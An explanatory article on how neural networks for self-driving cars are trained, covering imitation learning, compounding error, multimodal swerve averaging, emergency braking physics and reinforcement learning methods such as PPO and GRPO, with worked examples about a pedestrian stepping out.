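# How neural networks are trained to drive, and what the training should reward in an emergency

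## From sensor input to steering and braking, and what an emergency changes

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates, either with nobody at the controls or with a person who only supervises. Neural networks now do much of that work. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers give it examples or let it practise, and a training algorithm changes the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Improvement is measured by a training signal, which can be a recorded human action, a numerical score, or a comparison between two manoeuvres. On an ordinary bend, almost any competent driver's steering is a good enough signal. When a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, it is much harder to decide which behaviour to reward, and harder still if a swerve would hit somebody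 else.

*A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes ALVINN, a neural network that Pomerleau presented in 1989. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its middle layer had four units. Each of its 30 outputs stood for one steering position, and it had no control over the brakes. Pomerleau trained it on a human driver's steering commands over 150 metres of road. It then steered on a different stretch for up to 22 miles without anyone stepping in.

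### One decision on its way through the car

Suppose a pedestrian appears from behind a parked van on a city street. An approaching car first registers her through its sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each kind of sensor does in the company's driverless taxis. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Tesla relies almost entirely on eight cameras, according to its head of AI, Elluswamy, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

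The software then turns the raw measurements into a description of the scene that its later stages can use. Early systems described each object using facts a programmer had chosen, such as the type of vehicle, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains how Waymo moved away from this. Waymo's network still splits the scene into objects, but it learns during training which facts to keep about each one. It represents these facts as a string of numbers, which for a pedestrian might encode the position of her head, arms and legs. That would help predict whether she is about to leave the kerb.

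This fast component, called the "sensor fusion encoder" in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), runs alongside a slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. The slower model is meant for scenes that require general knowledge, and Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are clear. The slower model would be little use for the pedestrian, because models that reason word by word have long and unpredictable response times. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

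Both components feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates a trajectory, the car's planned path over the next few seconds with a speed at each point. Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, usually predicts about eight seconds ahead and updates its predictions every tenth of a second, according to The Robot Report. At that rate, almost a tenth of a second can pass between when a pedestrian appears and the first prediction that includes her.

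The controller comes last and turns the trajectory into a steering angle and a braking or driving force. Engineers treat steering (lateral control) and speed (longitudinal control) as separate problems where they can. Kuutti and colleagues found that most of the research projects they surveyed worked on only one of the two, for simplicity. This simplification stops working in an emergency because of how tyres behave.

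A network can also work without the explicit stages. Tesla's takes in up to about 30 seconds of video, along with speed, audio and navigation instructions. Elluswamy puts the total at roughly two billion tokens, or small pieces of data. The network reduces them to two numbers: the next steering angle and the next acceleration or braking value.

### Modular, end-to-end, and mixtures

In a modular system, perception, prediction, planning and control are separate programs with defined interfaces. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, written for General Motors, writes that such a system needs comparatively little data and that engineers can inspect and test each part by itself. But modular systems generalize poorly to new places and rare events, and Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, add that errors build up as they pass from one part to the next.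 An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a trajectory or control commands. It keeps improving with more driving data, but it needs a great deal of it, and when the network fails, engineers have trouble finding out why.

Elluswamy argues for the end-to-end design with the example of a puddle that fills the car's lane. Rules against entering the oncoming lane and against driving through deep water are both sensible, but here the car can't continue without breaking one of them. He calls this a "tiny trolley problem", after the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. The right choice depends on whether anything is coming the other way and whether the car can see far enough to know, so separate rules are not enough to decide it. This seems right as an argument against isolated rules, but it leaves out that a network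 weighing the whole scene must still have learned, from some signal, how bad a puddle is compared with the risk of hitting an oncoming lorry.

As of 2026, companies differ on whether to use pure end-to-end systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. According to The Robot Report, Wayve, a London company that supplies carmakers, says its model replaces the older "sense-plan-act" architecture. Waymo says it tried the same tools and found that pure end-to-end systems fell short of its safety standard at the scale it operates. In its mixed design, error signals run backwards through the whole network during training, as in an end-to-end system, but the network also outputs explicit objects and road maps that engineers can check. A separate onboard layer then tests every proposed trajectory against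 physical limits and traffic law.

General Motors describes a similar design, with one shared learned backbone, perception outputs that people can read, and guardrails that act on the trajectory. Agarwal presents it as the company's answer for "99% of everyday autonomous driving" and leaves the rare remainder, which probably includes emergencies, to a separate post. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) uses the same label for a more modular arrangement, with separate models for sensing, planning and acting, plus hand-written safety principles. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a second, safety-certified system for perception and planning. Zoox, in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), lists five functions (localization, perception, prediction, planning and control) and an independent collision check that has its own perception and can intervene.

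These labels are partly marketing. Understanding AI suggests that the differences may be smaller than either side admits, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which little is public. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has observed that "end-to-end" properly describes a way of training, so a network with several modules can qualify. For emergencies, it matters more whether anything outside the learned network can overrule it. Waymo, General Motors and Zoox each describe such a check. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's submission for European approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) product, makes the human driver responsible for intervening. Tesla can't rely on a human driver in its Austin taxis, which according to Elluswamy now carry passengers with no safety monitor.

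### How the network learns

The policy is the learned function that maps what the car observes to what it does. For example, it might map a particular camera view and speed to gentle braking.

In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to reproduce recorded expert driving. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write this as the search for weights that minimise

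(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ)),

where oᵢ is one of N recorded observations, yᵢ is what the expert did or the path the expert took, π(oᵢ) is the policy's own output, and L is a penalty that grows with the gap between them. If the recorded driver slowed for a zebra crossing and the policy's output was to hold speed, the penalty is large and the weights shift towards slowing. Tesla states that the network at the core of its product learns patterns that imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans".

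In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, nearly always in simulation, instead of learning from recorded answers. The algorithm makes actions that earn more reward more likely. For example, a simulated car that brakes early for a cyclist scores well, so early braking becomes more frequent. The reward function is the formula that scores what happens during a drive, for instance one point for every ten metres of progress and minus a thousand for a collision. The method does not determine what these numbers should be. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed. Over a whole drive, the algorithm maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number, usually just under 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less.

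Developers also need to know whether they are scoring a plan in open loop, against a fixed recording, or in closed loop, where the plan can change what happens next. Waymo compares open loop to stepping into a video replay, in which the other cars move but don't react. If the policy swerves in open loop, developers can measure only how far it departed from the recorded path. In closed loop, they can see whether the simulated driver behind brakes. Small errors also show up only in closed loop. Yang and colleagues give the example of a slight drift from the lane centre that grows until the car leaves the road.

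Many developers now combine these methods. They first train a policy by imitation, then train it further (post-training) using a stronger model as a teacher, comparisons between a preferred and a rejected trajectory, or rewards. Waymo, for example, uses reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a separate "Critic" model to identify poor driving.

### Time, distance and grip

An emergency manoeuvre is hard braking, steering or both, to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe. Four quantities determine what it can achieve.

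Time to collision is the number of seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. For a stationary obstacle, it is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's speed.

The delay is the time from when the danger becomes visible to when the car begins to slow. Sensing, computing and building up brake pressure all add to it. Before it slows, the car travels a distance equal to its speed times the delay.

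Braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. At 8 m/s², a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 48 metres from 100 km/h.

The last quantity is grip. A tyre can push against the road only so hard, and it has one budget for all directions. To a good approximation

a_long² + a_lat² ≤ a_max²,

where a_long is the braking deceleration, a_lat the sideways acceleration from steering, and a_max the most that the tyres and the road surface allow. A car that brakes at the limit has nothing left with which to turn. Because the terms are squares, however, giving up a little braking frees a surprising amount of steering: at 90% of maximum braking, about 44% of the grip is still available sideways. On a wet or icy road a_max falls and every option shrinks with it.

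### A pedestrian at 12 metres

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, so the time to collision is 0.86 seconds. The delay is 0.2 seconds and the grip limit is 8 m/s². The calculation treats the car as a single point and assumes that braking and steering reach full strength as soon as the delay ends.

During the delay the car travels 2.8 metres, which leaves 9.2 metres for braking, but it needs 12.1 metres to stop. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at a speed v given by v² = 13.9² − 2 × 8 × 9.2, which is 6.7 m/s, or about 24 km/h.

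If the car steers with 6 m/s², the grip limit leaves √(8² − 6²), or 5.3 m/s², for braking. The car then takes 0.78 seconds to cover the remaining 9.2 metres and moves ½ × 6 × 0.78², or about 1.8 metres, to the side. By then it is still going forward at about 35 km/h. Putting all the grip into steering would not move it further sideways, because it would arrive sooner and have less time to move across.

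| Manoeuvre | Forward speed on reaching the pedestrian's position | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 24 km/h | none |
| Steer at 6 m/s², brake at 5.3 m/s² | 35 km/h | 1.8 m |
| Steer at 8 m/s², no braking | 50 km/h | 1.8 m |

With an empty lane alongside, the middle row looks best. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move a little over a metre sideways to clear a pedestrian standing still in the centre of its path. But if she keeps walking towards the side to which the car swerves, she covers about 1.4 metres in the same second, and the gap closes. A real car also needs time to build up sideways force, so 1.8 metres of sideways movement is optimistic.

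If there is also a cyclist on the left and a wall on the right, with no gap wide enough for the car on either side of the pedestrian, the car faces an unavoidable collision, meaning that no action it can physically take prevents every collision. The car, which is carrying passengers, can hit the pedestrian at 24 km/h or swerve into the cyclist or the wall at about 35 km/h. The likely injuries depend on the speed and on who is hit, but physics doesn't determine which outcome the training should have favoured.

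With no delay before braking, the car would hit her at about 3 km/h instead of 24. With a one-second delay, it would hit her at the full 50. Had it been travelling at 44 km/h when she stepped out, with everything else unchanged, it would have stopped in time. So a good part of the outcome depends on what the policy learned about ordinary driving, such as how fast to pass a parked van. Elluswamy shows a clip in which Tesla's software brakes hard because a car ahead is turning more sharply than a lane change requires, before that car skids into the barrier. But the earlier the car acts, the weaker its evidence of danger. Sometimes there will have been no real danger, and the car will have made an emergency manoeuvre for nothing (a false activation), perhaps with a surprised driver close behind.

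The swerve is also much sharper than everyday driving requires. Tesla treats 3 m/s² as the regulatory threshold for sideways acceleration and reports that its system exceeds it 55 to 75% less often than people driving its cars manually. The swerve in the example needs 6 m/s², twice that threshold. A policy trained mostly on normal driving would have very few examples of such a swerve to learn from, whatever training signal its developers used.

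### Five places to look for the signal

Proposals for where the training signal should come from fall into five views.

- Human drivers should supply it, because recordings of good driving contain judgement that nobody has managed to write down.
- Scored outcomes in simulation should supply it, because there a policy can meet thousands of emergencies, crash in many of them and learn from the result.
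- Fixed limits outside the learned policy should govern the dangerous cases, because engineers can check a written limit in a way that they cannot check a network.
- Expected harm should be the measure, meaning the probability of each collision multiplied by the injury it would probably cause, so that the car can compare a pedestrian at 24 km/h with a cyclist at 35.
- Public judgement and law should set the objective, because a choice about who bears a risk on a public road does not belong to the manufacturer alone.

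## The case for learning from human drivers

Experienced drivers slow down beside a row of parked vans without being able to say exactly how much or why. They creep forward at a junction to show that they intend to go. Nobody has written these habits down as rules complete enough for a computer to follow, but recordings of people driving capture them. This is the main reason for training networks on human driving.

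Human driving data is also plentiful. Every kilometre that somebody drives in a car with cameras adds examples, and nobody has to label them because the driver's own steering and braking serve as the answers. Learning from people also helps a car behave as others on the road expect. Someone following a taxi expects it to brake where a person would, and a car with better but stranger habits could be harder to share a road with. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Waymo, compares traffic to a conversation in which road users constantly respond to one another. In the study, one network learns from recorded motion to predict several road users at once, including the car itself, so learning to drive and learning what others will do are largely the same task.

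### What the imitation loss measures

When the policy's output is a path, the imitation loss often measures the gap between that path and the recorded one as a squared distance:

L = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖²,

where yₜ is the recorded driver's position at moment t, ŷₜ is the position the network planned, and T is the number of moments. Suppose a driver approaching a zebra crossing covered 20 metres in two seconds, and the network planned to cover 26. That point is 6 metres off and adds 36 to the sum.

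The training algorithm then works out, for every weight in the network, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. These slopes together form the gradient, ∇L. The algorithm moves all the weights a small step in the downhill direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights and η for the size of the step. The next time a similar crossing comes up, the network plans slightly less than 26 metres. Baniodeh and colleagues took each step on a batch of 512 examples.

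Other versions differ only in how they measure the gap. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute distance instead of its square. Waymo's network divides motion into a fixed vocabulary of small displacements, called motion tokens, and predicts the next one much as a language model predicts the next word. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that matches what happened. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

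None of these formulas has a term for collisions or running red lights. A policy learns to avoid both only because the recorded drivers usually did. Yang and colleagues point out that two paths can be equally close to the recording even though one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

### From ALVINN to half a million hours

In 1989 Pomerleau trained ALVINN on simulated road images, each with a computed steering direction. Around 1991 he began training it on the steering of a person at the wheel. Nvidia's DAVE-2, which Bojarski and colleagues described in 2016, also copied human steering, with a much larger network and about 72 hours of driving. Extra cameras to the left and right of the central one showed the road as it would look from a car that had drifted, and the engineers labelled those images with the steering that would bring the car back. Xu and colleagues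 credit both systems with showing that learned control could replace hand-written rules, but note that the systems coped badly with rare situations and unfamiliar places.

Waymo's ChauffeurNet, published by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale in 2018, learned from a drawn overhead view of the scene that showed other vehicles as boxes. Plain copying wasn't enough, even with 30 million training examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The researchers therefore shifted the car off its recorded path in some examples and drew a smooth return. They also added explicit penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. So part of the training signal in this well-known demonstration of imitation came from engineers rather than drivers.

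Datasets have since grown enormously, and several groups have measured how much the extra data helps. Besides the Waymo study, the main papers are *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, and *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration with the carmaker Li Auto.

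| Study | Recorded driving | Open loop: match with the recorded path | Closed loop: driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | improves steadily with training compute | failures fall steadily with training compute |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | improves, with diminishing returns | no improvement after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | up to 30,000 hours | error falls as a power of the amount of data | safety gains slow between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations |

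The studies broadly agree that more data reduces open-loop error, with diminishing returns. Zheng and colleagues found that the error is proportional to X^−0.188, where X is the number of demonstrations. Doubling the data cuts the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about forty times as much data. Naumann and colleagues estimated that, starting from 8,192 hours of data, reducing the error in the planned path's endpoint by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 5% would take 273,000 more. A network with a larger image-processing part needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result, so the amount of data was not the only limit on performance.

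The two studies' closed-loop results differ. Naumann and colleagues' simulated cars left the road about once per kilometre, on motorways with little traffic, and neither more data nor a bigger planning component helped. Waymo's policies kept improving. But the Waymo study counts a simulated drive as a failure if the policy collides or if it makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. It pools these failures, so a policy can improve its score just by matching human pace. Waymo's networks also receive a processed description of the scene instead of raw images, which removes a large source of error. Imitation at this scale probably improves ordinary driving, but the evidence that it prevents crashes is weaker.

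Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) give a reason in *DriveVLA-W0* to be cautious about using path error to measure safety. They trained a small and a large version of one network on 70 million frames. The large version followed the recorded paths slightly more closely but had a collision rate about 14% higher. Their test set had only 100 scenarios, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

They also argue that a driver's actions carry too little information to train a large network, since each moment supplies only a few numbers. In one of their designs, training on 70 million frames instead of 700,000 reduced the average path error only from 1.54 to 1.48 metres. When the network also had to predict camera images, the error fell to 1.06 metres. However, a second design reached 1.11 metres from actions alone, so this limit seems to depend on the network's design.

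### How small mistakes compound

Recordings of good drivers mostly cover the situations that good driving leads to. A policy trained on them that makes a small mistake ends up slightly outside those situations, where its next output is less reliable and may take it further out. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift and the resulting buildup of mistakes compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at any one step, measured on the expert's own drives. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

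J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a policy that never recovers from a mistake. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total, are then wrong. A ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second has 6,000 steps. At an error rate of one in 100,000, the expected number of bad steps would be 0.06 if mistakes did not affect later steps, but it is about 180 if the first mistake makes every later step wrong. In the second case, doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the expected number.

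Most real mistakes are easier to recover from, because a car that is ten centimetres off centre can steer back. The choice of loss matters too. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a bound for the −log p loss on how much the policy's whole drives can differ from the expert's. The bound doesn't get worse as drives get longer, and it tightens as the number of recorded drives, n, increases. However, it assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, which people don't. It is also of little use for emergencies, because a policy could satisfy it and still fail completely in a situation that arises less than once in n drives.

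Ross and colleagues' own remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes which situations the expert labels:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded drives.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train again on all of it, and repeat.

In step 3, the expert in effect answers the question "Do I agree with the learner's action?", as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) puts it. If the policy drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the expert answers that the car should steer gently away, which gives the next policy an example of how to recover.

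With enough rounds, the guarantee becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant,

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a drift within the lane, u is small, and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. With u = 10, the term uTε in the ten-minute example is 0.6.

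The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the policy's mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that without an assumption like this, no algorithm can avoid error that grows with the square of the drive's length, even if it can consult the expert throughout training. In an emergency, recovery is often impossible. If a policy holds its speed for half a second after a pedestrian steps out, even an expert may be unable to prevent a collision.

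DAgger is also awkward to use on real roads, because step 2 lets a poor policy drive. Ross and colleagues tested it on steering in a racing video game. Yang and colleagues describe recent systems that follow the same pattern in simulation, using a stronger model or recorded expert driving as the teacher.

### Copying the wrong cue

A network can match its recordings well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can achieve a low loss on the recordings by braking when the light is on and ignoring pedestrians. On the road, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so the network may never start braking. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light predicts braking in all of them.

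The car's own recent motion is a similar cue. A car that was braking a tenth of a second ago is almost always still braking. ChauffeurNet hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples to make the network rely on the scene. Naumann and colleagues leave out past motion because it "can overwhelmingly indicate future states", but their network still receives the current acceleration, which provides much the same information. Zheng and colleagues suspect that causal confusion is why their policies learned traffic rules less reliably than navigation.

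This shortcut would do the most harm at the start of an emergency. The car has been cruising when the pedestrian appears, and in nearly all recordings a car that has been cruising keeps cruising.

### Half swerve left, half swerve right

Suppose a ladder lies in the middle of a wide road. Half of the recorded drivers passed it 1.8 metres to the left and half 1.8 metres to the right. Let y be the network's sideways movement, with left as positive. The expected squared error is

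½(y − 1.8)² + ½(y + 1.8)² = y² + 3.24,

which is smallest at y = 0. The network learns to drive straight at the ladder, which none of the drivers did. If 60% of them had gone left, the best answer would be 0.36 metres to the left, and the car would still hit it.

Absolute error is not much better. If drivers split evenly between swerving left and right, every position from 1.8 metres left to 1.8 metres right has the same expected error, so the loss does not favour a swerve over a collision. If a small majority swerves to one side, the expected error is lowest at the full swerve to that side.

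Naumann and colleagues' network produces a single path, so its input includes whether the car is meant to turn or change lanes. This resolves the ambiguity at a junction, but a navigation system can't specify which way to go round a ladder in the road.

The more general solution is to let the network represent several options:

- A mixture output consists of several complete paths, each with a probability. For the ladder, the network would give 0.5 to a path on the left and 0.5 to one on the right.
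- A token output builds the path one small movement at a time. Once the network has drawn a first movement to the left, it chooses the next one given that the car is already going left, so the path stays on one side.
- A diffusion output starts from random numbers and refines them into a path over several steps. Different starting numbers lead to different sides. Flow matching is a close relative that learns a more direct route from the noise to the path.

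Li and colleagues compared direct regression to one path, tokens, and flow matching on the same underlying network. On a public dataset of about 100,000 frames, regression scored best and tokens worst. With 70 million frames, the order reversed. Compared with regression, tokens had a 35% lower collision rate and flow matching a 12% lower one. The researchers attribute the reversal to the much more complex range of paths in the larger dataset, which a single regressed path represents poorly. That fits the averaging problem, although the experiment didn't isolate it.

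These outputs keep the options separate, but their probabilities reflect only how often people took each one. If 70% of startled drivers swerved left into the oncoming lane and 30% swerved right onto an empty verge, a well-trained network would give the left swerve a probability of 0.7. Zheng and colleagues' system follows the path with the highest confidence score. Waymo's experiment sampled 128 paths and picked the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustable bonus for progress. Either rule would probably send the car left. To make the car choose the verge, developers need another signal, such as the rewards or comparisons used in post-training.

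### Emergencies in the driving logs

Most logged driving is ordinary. Lian and colleagues cite a figure of 73.9% for straight driving in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, and lane keeping makes up 91.8% of Naumann and colleagues' data. Developers rarely publish how many emergency manoeuvres their data contains, but the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study (2006) allows a rough estimate. Dingus and colleagues at Virginia Tech fitted ordinary people's cars with cameras and sensors. Over about two million miles, they recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, meaning events that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre.

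At that rate, the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study would contain about 2,100 near-crashes. Each 30-second clip yields about nine training examples, so near-crashes would account for about 19,000 of the 541 million examples, or one in 28,000. Waymo used trained safety drivers, who presumably have fewer near-crashes, but it also filtered the clips for interesting scenes, which would raise the proportion. Because the imitation loss is an average over all examples, a policy could handle every near-crash badly and the loss would hardly rise.

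Human drivers are probably also poor teachers in an emergency. Green's review *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) puts the typical braking response to a surprise at about 1.5 seconds. The pedestrian in the earlier example stepped out 0.86 seconds before the car would reach her, so a surprised driver would hit her at 50 km/h, before starting to brake. In the recording, the car would hold its speed until impact, and a policy trained to copy it would do the same.

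People also tend to choose the wrong manoeuvre. Adams's 1994 review of research on braking and steering reports that drivers facing an obstacle usually brake, even when steering would have avoided it. Many also brake too gently, which is why carmakers introduced brake assist, a system that applies full braking pressure when the driver hits the pedal quickly. Where a collision was unavoidable, the recording shows a reflex and shouldn't be read as the driver's considered judgement about who should be hit.

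Developers can choose to train on better drivers, and they have good reason to, because recordings of real driving include bad driving. In NAVSIM, a benchmark built from such recordings, Lian and colleagues found one driver on the wrong side of the road in Singapore and another turning left through a red light in Las Vegas. But careful drivers have fewer emergencies, so selecting for them makes examples of emergencies, which are the most valuable, even rarer.

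### Where more examples could come from

One reply is to search the logs for near-misses and give them more weight. Xu and colleagues propose scoring each scene s by

V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s),

where R is how dangerous the scene is, U is how uncertain the current policy is about it, D is how different it is from the existing training data, and the w's are weights that engineers choose. Zheng and colleagues show that such targeting can work. They doubled the examples of two difficult kinds of scene while keeping the total amount of data fixed, and the path error in those scenes fell by 10 to 17%. Quadrupling them cut it by 23 to 33%. The additions were small, from hundreds to thousands of demonstrations. But the scenes involved moving between main roads and side roads, where the recorded drivers presumably knew what to do. In near-crashes the recorded action may itself be poor.

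Synthetic perturbations, such as DAVE-2's side cameras and ChauffeurNet's shifted paths, supply examples of recoveries that drivers rarely needed to make. They work well for a car that has drifted in its lane, because almost everyone agrees that it should return to the centre. But to create such examples for a car sliding towards a cyclist, engineers would first have to decide what the right recovery is.

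Generated scenes have a similar gap, because no human drove through them. Xu and colleagues describe world models, networks that can produce realistic video of driving, including rare events and alternative versions of real ones. Waymo says it is impossible to find every rare case on the road, and uses simulation for events such as a car cutting across three motorway lanes. However realistic the scene, the right response has to come from a person in a driving simulator, a planning program, a reward, or a model of how a competent driver would respond. Only using a person in the simulator still counts as learning from human drivers, and it is slow and expensive.

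Human takeovers come closest to what DAgger requires, because they happen in situations that the policy itself created. Yang and colleagues' TakeAD method uses takeovers to improve a policy already trained by imitation. Supervised systems such as Tesla's could supply many takeovers. But a driver who takes over may have prevented a crash or may simply have been nervous, and the log can't show what the car would have done next. In sudden emergencies, the same slow human reactions also delay the correction.

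Perhaps the better answer for defenders of imitation is that drivers prevent many emergencies. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 44 km/h instead of 50 would have stopped in time. Careful drivers slow down beside parked vans every day, so recordings contain many examples of this, but in nearly all of them nobody steps out. The imitation loss gives such a slowdown no more weight than any other recorded change of speed, even though it might have prevented a collision.

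## The case for learning from scored outcomes in simulation

Recordings of careful driving almost never show a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, but engineers can simulate it. They can run the same street a thousand times, changing when the pedestrian appears, and let the simulated car hit her whenever it arrives too fast. No one is hurt, and each collision lowers the score of the decisions that led to it, including the choice of speed three seconds before she appeared.

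A policy trained this way practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it learns to recover from them, which recordings of good drivers rarely show. It can also become better than human drivers. A policy that brakes after 0.2 seconds scores higher than one that takes as long as a surprised driver, so training makes the quick reaction more likely even if no human has ever shown it. Training this way also solves the problem of the ladder in the road, because driving straight at it scores badly and passing it on either side scores well.

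Simulators also produce experience very quickly. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple simulator that simulates 7.2 million kilometres of driving an hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. It can match the total distance of the 100-Car study in under half an hour.

### From a score to a change in the policy

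The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a drive, Σ γᵗrₜ. The discount γ determines how much a crash counts against the decisions before it. At ten decisions a second, a collision three seconds after a decision is 30 steps away. It counts at 74% of its full penalty with γ = 0.99, but at only 4% with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the decision to slow down beside the van would therefore get almost no credit for preventing the collision.

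In imitation learning, the recorded action shows the network which way to change. A score of −1,000 contains no such direction. The policy-gradient method gets round this by having the policy output a probability for each possible action, trying actions at random according to those probabilities, and then adjusting them. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give the usual form:

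∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) Aₜ,

where J is the expected return, N the number of sampled decisions, and π(aₜ | oₜ) the probability the policy gave to the action it took. Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from that situation. Without Aₜ, this would be imitation learning with the policy's own actions as the examples. The advantage makes the copying selective, so the policy repeats what went better than usual and avoids what went worse.

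Many systems estimate the advantage with a second network, called a critic, which predicts the return V from each situation:

Aₜ = rₜ + γV(next situation) − V(current situation).

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 8.0 as the car approaches the van at 50 km/h. The car brakes and receives a reward of −0.1 for lost progress, but the critic predicts a return of 9.0 from the slower state. With γ close to 1, the advantage is about +0.9, so training makes braking more likely.

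The scores come from the old policy's drives, so they go out of date if one update changes the policy a lot. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) therefore limits each update. It computes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one, and ignores any gain from moving ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.1 or 0.2. If ε is 0.2, making a good action more than 20% more likely produces no further gain from that batch of drives.

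Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which driving researchers took over from work on language models, needs no critic. It compares several attempts at the same scene:

1. Sample a group of G trajectories from the current policy.
2. Simulate each trajectory and give it a score rᵢ.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each one.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, so that Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / spread.
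5. Make trajectories with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely.

In the version that Lian and colleagues use, the last step maximises the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·KL.

The first part is the PPO limit, with ε = 0.2. KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

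Suppose a car pulls out of a side street, and the policy samples four responses. Their scores have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.39.

| Sampled trajectory | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed and hit the car | 0 | −0.375 | −0.96 |
| Swerve into oncoming traffic | 0 | −0.375 | −0.96 |
| Brake late and hard | 0.6 | +0.225 | +0.58 |
| Brake early | 0.9 | +0.525 | +1.35 |

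Because of the division by the spread, a scene in which all the scores lie between 0.90 and 0.92 produces advantages as large as this one does, even though the differences between its scores are unimportant. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, which is a particular problem when every option ends in a collision.

The policy must also sample a good trajectory before training can reinforce it. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew eight trajectories for the same scene from their imitation-trained network. The trajectories differed by an average of only 2 centimetres, so none of them was a swerve that training could reward.

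### What a simulator can show after a swerve

Suppose the car swerves left to avoid a pedestrian while another car is coming up behind it in the left lane. Whether the swerve was a good idea depends partly on what the other driver does, and simulators differ in how they model that driver's behavior.

| Kind of simulator | What the policy receives after the swerve | What other road users do |
|---|---|---|
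| Replayed log | the original recording, or object positions recalculated for the car's new place | follow their recorded paths |
| Reconstructed 3D scene | new camera images drawn from the car's actual position | often follow their recorded paths |
| Game engine | computer-drawn images | follow scripts or simple rules |
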